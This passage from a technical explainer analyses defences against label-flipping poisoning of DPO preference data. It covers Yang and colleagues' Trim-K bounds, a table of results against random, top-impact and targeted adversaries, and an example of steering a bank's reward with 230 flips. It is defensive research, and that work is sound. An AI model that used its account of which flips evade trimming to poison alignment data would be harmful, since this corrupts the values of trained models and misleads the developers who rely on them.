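Trim-K reduces the damage that the worst possible ten label flips can do from 0.20 to 0.12, but it also prevents the model from learning anything about the bank, even when no labels are poisoned.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for any set of at most K flips among N comparisons, the distance is at most

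B + Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. The second term limits the effect of flips that survive the trimming. B is the change that trimming itself would cause on clean labels. The developer can't measure B without those labels, but it is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the scores that Trim-K removed.

K flips can't shift ordinary DPO's average gradient by more than S/N, because S is the sum of the K highest scores. The limit a developer can calculate for Trim-K is therefore always higher than the one for DPO. In the example, the limits are 0.41 for Trim-K and 0.20 for DPO, even though Trim-K does better in the worst case. Trim-K improves on DPO only if B is well below its own limit, which happens when training on the removed comparisons would have much the same effect as training on the rest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem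 doesn't rank the methods.

A small change in the gradient can cause a large change in the trained model. Yang and colleagues bound how far the trained weights can move by dividing the bound on the gradient change by μ, the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction that training uses. Adding a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the reference model raises the divisor to μ + λ, but the penalty also introduces error because it limits what the model learns from clean labels.

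Soft-Trim-K is a gentler version that keeps every comparison but gives the high-scoring ones less weight. With Yang and colleagues' settings, the top-ranked comparison keeps about 9% of its weight, and the weight rises to nearly 100% at the cutoff.

### Trim-K against 48,000 flips

Yang and colleagues tested both versions in the experiment where rDPO had done well against random flips but badly against deliberately chosen ones. They set K to the true number of flips, 48,000 out of 160,000. The figures are again distances from the policy that DPO learned on clean labels.

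| Method | Random flips | Top-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with a penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The top-impact result is the best that Trim-K could achieve with this K, because that adversary flips exactly the labels that Trim-K removes. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from losing those comparisons, and Yang and colleagues found the same distance when they ran Trim-K with K = 48,000 on a dataset with no flips. Soft-Trim-K produced a distance of only 0.007 on clean data, but it gave less protection.

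The targeted adversary chose flips by the direction of each shift as well as its size, so Trim-K removed only 42% of them. The remaining 112,000 comparisons still contained 27,768 flips, so the flip rate fell only from 30% to about 25%. Trim-K also discarded 27,768 honest labels, about a quarter of the total, and the model ended up further from the clean policy than under DPO.

Trim-K did much better against targeted flips with the penalty, but most of the gain came from the penalty itself. The penalty alone reduced the distance to the clean policy from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO still came slightly closer.

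To check whether the scores mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the penalty but chose the same number of comparisons at random. Choosing by score gave a distance 0.009 lower than choosing at random under the targeted attack and 0.028 lower under the top-impact attack. On clean data, choosing by score gave a distance 0.009 higher, because the model also learns more from high-scoring comparisons.

Trim-K's advantage over DPO depends on a large attack. In the smaller tests on three datasets, Trim-K with a penalty produced a policy further from the clean policy than DPO did when the adversary flipped 5% of the labels, but a closer one at 20% and 30%.

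All these results come from log-linear policies, in which the scores never change. Yang and colleagues also tried a small neural network on top of fixed text features, again with 30% targeted flips. The distance was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for Trim-K with a penalty. Recalculating the scores during training lowered the last figure to 0.106. Yang and colleagues have not proved a guarantee for neural networks or tested Trim-K on a full language model.

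### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on intent

The bound for Trim-K holds as long as no more than K labels are flipped in total, whether by tired raters, faulty software or saboteurs who know about the defence. The proof uses no probability model and makes no assumption about why labels were flipped. A developer who relies on the bound therefore doesn't have to separate error from sabotage, which is often impossible when comparisons are anonymous.

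The developer still has to choose K and can't work it out from the comparisons. K must be large enough to cover the tampered labels, and also the honest mistakes if the developer wants to undo those. In a dataset of 160,000 comparisons, a 10% rate of honest mistakes alone requires a K of at least 16,000. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, but raising K removes more honest data.

With 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues tried choosing K by how close each trained model came to the clean policy, which a real developer would not have. For Trim-K without a penalty, the best K was 0 (no trimming) in eight of nine runs. With a penalty, it was 32% of the dataset, the largest value they tried, in eight of nine runs. The K that gives the best model can therefore be far from the number of flipped labels.

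The guarantee also allows a great deal of harm on a narrow subject. In the earlier example, an adversary flips 230 of 500 comparisons about a bank in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. Suppose that the bank is a separate feature of size 1 and that Trim-K keeps all 500 comparisons because others have higher scores. The flips shift the average gradient by only 0.14% of one label's maximum effect, but the curvature in that direction is also small because so few comparisons concern the bank. Even if trimming added no error of its own, dividing the shift by the curvature would allow the bank's reward to rise by about 2.3, which is more than the 2 the adversary needed.
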